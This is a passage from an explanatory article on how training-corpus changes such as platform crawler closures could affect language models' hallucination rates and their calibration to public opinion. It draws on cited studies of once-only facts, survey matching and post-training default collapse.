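The theorem gives no reason to expect a model to invent facts that the text repeats, such as the titles of well-known articles, or facts that follow rules, such as sums. It also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the original results also assume that unseen facts are about equally common. Without that assumption, the error term grows with the corpus, and for a large enough corpus the bound no longer rules anything out.

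In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that unseen statements are equally plausible, because in science some guesses are much better than others. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA, then checked the proposals against results published after the models' knowledge cutoff. Models whose training data had more facts that appeared only once made more correct discoveries. A higher share of such facts can therefore lead to good guesses as well as fabrications.

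In a 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues extend the theorem to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". If 20% of birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They also show that a calibrated model can come close to this minimum, so nobody could prove a much higher one.

The result doesn't mean a finished assistant must invent answers, since it could decline to answer when unsure. Kalai and colleagues blame much of the remaining guessing on how developers test models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for answering "I don't know." They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question. At a threshold of 90%, a right answer would earn one point and a wrong one would lose nine, so guessing would raise a model's expected score only if it was more than 90% sure.

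### What losing a second source could do

A closure could raise the once-only share by removing the second mention of some facts. Suppose a corpus covers 100 facts about a city's rents. A newspaper and a tenants' forum both report 80 of them, and only the forum reports the other 20. The once-only share is 20 of 180 mentions, or 11%. If the newspaper then blocks crawlers but copies of half its reports survive on other sites, 60 facts appear once and 40 appear twice. The share rises to 60 of 140 mentions, or 43%.

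This is an inference from the theorem, which does not cover closures, and the effect can also go the other way. If the newspaper stayed open and the forum withheld only its threads about the 20 unrepeated facts, the once-only share would fall to zero because the corpus would no longer mention them. The theorem would then allow the model to invent fewer facts, although the model would know less about the city. The theorem compares a model with the text that remains, but users may ask about the withheld facts.

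The size of the effect depends on how widely other sites repeat a fact. Fan and colleagues found many copies of New York Times material elsewhere, so a major national story would probably still be available from several sources. Routine local facts are more likely to be lost.

Miao and Kearns (2025) come closest to testing this inference in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They first trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements the models generated rose from about 0 to about 50%. They then fine-tuned small versions of two older language models, T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. These models also generated fewer false statements when fewer facts appeared only once.

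Varying how often facts repeat is similar to adding or removing second sources. But Miao and Kearns chose the repetitions at random, whereas a closure removes the text of particular writers. They also used synthetic or highly structured data, so the results may not apply to a large model trained on the web.

A developer might offset some of the loss by repeating the sources that remain. When Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training, the smallest T5 model invented about 40% fewer facts, although its calibration got worse. GPT-2 improved by only 8–10%, and only when the repetition came early. Olmo 3's developers already repeat high-scoring pages up to seven times, so losing a source may affect its training less than a count of websites suggests.

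### Comparing a model's answers with a survey

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues developed the standard way to compare models with public opinion. They gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys of Americans and recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer. After excluding refusals, they compared these probabilities with the shares of people who chose each answer.

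They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Moving probability from "a great deal" to "a fair amount" adds less to the distance than moving the same amount to "not at all". They divided the distance by its maximum and subtracted the result from 1, so a perfect match scores 1.

When a question has only two answers, the distance is the difference in the share choosing one of them. Suppose 60% of a city's adults support a rent cap and 40% oppose it. If a change in the corpus leads a base model to answer 66/34, its distance from public opinion is 0.06. If post-training then moves the split to 95/5, the distance rises to 0.35.

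Santurkar and colleagues found a pattern like this in OpenAI's models. The base model davinci scored between 0.768 and 0.792 against every ideological group from very conservative to very liberal. A later model trained with human feedback, text-davinci-003, matched all the groups less well, scoring between 0.661 and 0.721, and gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. All nine models represented people over 65 and widowed people poorly.

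*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to many countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of 2,556 questions from international surveys. The paper compared an Anthropic assistant's answers with those of survey respondents using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the answer options. The assistant's answers were closest to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

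The assistant also gave much more uniform answers than people did. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, although 41.2% of Americans and 83% of Russians had chosen it. When asked to answer as a Russian, it often produced a stereotype. For example, it gave a 74% probability to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is unacceptable, which about 31% of Russian respondents chose. Durmus and colleagues suggest that the model may have seen too little text from some countries to learn more than superficial associations. If they are right, a closure that removed a group's own writing could make such stereotypes worse, but they did not test this.

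A high similarity score can also be misleading. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compared an Olmo 3.1 assistant's estimates of opinion with surveys from 66 countries and regions. Mongolia had the second-highest score because opinion there is spread almost evenly across the answers, so a model could match it well without knowing anything about the country.

### Describing disagreement and reproducing it

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) separates two tasks that earlier studies had often mixed. A model can answer many times as an individual, so that its answers add up to a distribution, or it can estimate directly what share of people would choose each answer. The researchers tested three base models and their post-trained versions on 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey, for Americans in general and for six groups such as Republicans and Protestants.

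The table shows the average share of probability that each model put on the wrong answers compared with the survey. Lower is better, and a model that gave all four options equal probability would score 0.271.

| Model | Answering as individuals | Estimating the split |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.263 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.278 |
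| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.372 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.185 |

A post-trained model may therefore correctly estimate that 60% of adults support a rent cap, yet support the cap nearly every time it answers as an individual adult. Claude Opus 4.6, which was tested only on estimating, had the lowest error, at 0.142.

Base models did better as individuals, but by this measure they beat assigning every answer the same probability in only 11 of 21 comparisons. On a measure that gives credit for choosing a neighbouring answer, they did so in 20 of 21. They also shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. Closures would therefore affect base models that already reproduce public opinion only approximately.

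Post-training probably harms this kind of calibration most on contested questions. *SimBench* (2025) found that base models predicted human answers better than instruction-tuned models did when people disagreed, but worse when people agreed.

### What one-sided post-training removes

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested what happens when post-training favours one side of a disagreement. They used CDEval, which has 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that express opposite values. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions cover six cultural contrasts, such as individual freedom versus loyalty to a group.

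The researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on example answers, with a separate copy of each model for each side of each contrast. They also trained Llama with rewards learned from preferences, and GPT-4.1 mini directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They kept 1,536 questions for testing, including every question about work or family.

The table shows Llama's results after training on example answers, averaged over its twelve copies. The last column shows the first remedy the researchers tried.

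| Share of test questions on which the model... | Before | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| favours the trained side when asked neutrally | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| follows instructions to take either side | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| recognises which answer fits each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The researchers call the change in the first row default collapse and the change in the second a loss of steerability. Both were just as severe on work and family questions, which the models had never trained on. The first row records only which side a model favours, so a 51/49 split counts the same as 99/1. It shows a consistent default but does not measure how far the model is from public opinion.

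The loss of steerability was much smaller when Llama answered in its own words. An AI judge rated these answers from 1 to 7, where 4 was balanced and 7 fully followed the instruction. The average rating for instructions to take the untrained side fell from 6.28 to 5.12. The model could often still argue for a view that it no longer selected in multiple-choice questions.

Dierking and colleagues also simulated disagreement among the people whose preferences train a model, by randomly reversing some of the preferences. With a 75/25 split, the strongest reward training made Llama favour the majority's side on 93% of questions, about the same as with unanimous preferences. With a 55/45 split, it did so on 70%. Training can therefore turn a majority view into a nearly universal default even when the preference data includes the minority view.

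The training was repeated on Pew questions that divided very liberal Democrats from very conservative Republicans. Before training, the model took the liberal position on 82% of the political test questions. After training towards either group, it took that group's position on an average of 93% of them, and steerability fell from 46% to 31%.

The first remedy, recognition training, taught the narrowed models only to identify which answer matched a described view. This restored steerability but left the models' default answers mostly unchanged. The second, stance-distribution matching, changes those defaults. A developer chooses how often answers should take each position, an AI judge rates the model's answers, and training rewards positions that appear too rarely. In two trials on a Llama 3 model, this moved the spread of answers on one value closer to the target, but ordinary rewards still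 pushed answers on another value to one side.

The second method is less proven. It sets one target for all relevant questions together, so a model could meet it while always supporting rent caps in one city and always opposing them in another. The researchers have not yet shown that it preserves steerability. Their main experiments also used deliberately one-sided training, with one run per setting. Companies combine many aims in post-training, so the figures don't show how much any commercial assistant has lost.

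### How much of a corpus change would survive

Dierking and colleagues' mathematics helps to show what post-training would do to a change in the corpus. In the simplest case, every answer on one side earns the same reward, and so does every answer on the other. Training then multiplies the odds of the better-rewarded side:

new odds = old odds × exp(βΔ)

Here Δ is the difference in reward, and β is larger when training lets the model move further from its starting point. In the rent-cap example, training multiplies the odds by 9.8, moving the model from 66/34 to 95/5. If the corpus had not changed and the base model had stayed at 60/40, the same training would have moved it to about 94/6, so the six-point difference between the two base models shrinks to 1.4 points after training.

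If post-training rewarded both sides equally, all six points would remain. So the effect of a closure on an assistant's opinions depends partly on whether its developer trains it to take sides.

### Whose disagreement a model should match

Judging distributional calibration requires choosing a population. For a question about rent caps, it might be a city's tenants, its landlords, all its adults or the whole country. Santurkar and colleagues point out that no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion, and that matching some groups would mean repeating racist views. They offer their scores as a way to examine models and warn against treating the scores as a target.

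The training corpus is not a neutral choice of population either, because it gives more weight to people who write a lot. Restricting access to a platform could even bring a model closer to public opinion, if the text removed came mostly from an overrepresented group.

The case for matching is strongest when the user wants to know what a population thinks. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) gives the examples of social scientists who use models to simulate economic games or run preliminary user studies, and a Californian who wonders how other Californians might vote on a ballot measure. The Californian needs only an accurate estimate, while the social scientists may need the model's answers to vary as people's do.

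Matching makes less sense when someone asks a chatbot once whether a city should cap rents. A model that matched a 60/40 split in opinion would argue for the cap to six users in ten and against it to the other four. Supporters of Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window, the range of views a society considers acceptable, want the model to describe the reasonable positions to every user, which requires someone to decide which positions are reasonable.

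Under steerable pluralism, a model may have a default as long as users can change it. Dierking and colleagues defend this flexibility with the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with meat until it learns that the user is vegan. Santurkar and colleagues warn that adapting to each user's politics could create echo chambers. Other researchers want to use social choice theory, the study of how groups with conflicting preferences make decisions, to decide which values a model should follow.

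A model should not match its answers to public opinion where the evidence clearly favours one side. If 30% of people believe that vaccines cause autism, a model should not give that answer 30% of the time, though it should report the figure when asked what people believe. Many political questions involve disagreements about both evidence and values. Whether a rent cap reduced building in a particular city is a question of evidence, and the model's confidence should fit that evidence. The arguments for pluralism apply to whether protecting current tenants is worth some lost building, because that is a question of values.

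Both Overton and steerable pluralism require a model to have learned the arguments on each side. Platform restrictions could therefore matter even if post-training makes the model's default answers perfectly balanced, because a model trained on little writing by tenants may present their case badly.

### Testing closures directly

None of the studies described here measures either kind of calibration before and after a platform closure. In the closest result, Fan and colleagues found that a model trained without opted-out text was worse at rejecting falsified claims, which concerns its accuracy rather than its confidence.

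Their models would allow a first test of factual calibration without any new training. Researchers could calculate expected calibration error from the probabilities each model gives to the options in multiple-choice tests. To test the argument about second sources, they would also need to count how often particular facts appear in each corpus, treating different wordings of a fact as the same. They could then check whether the model trained without opted-out text makes more mistakes about facts that had lost their second source than about equally common facts that had not.
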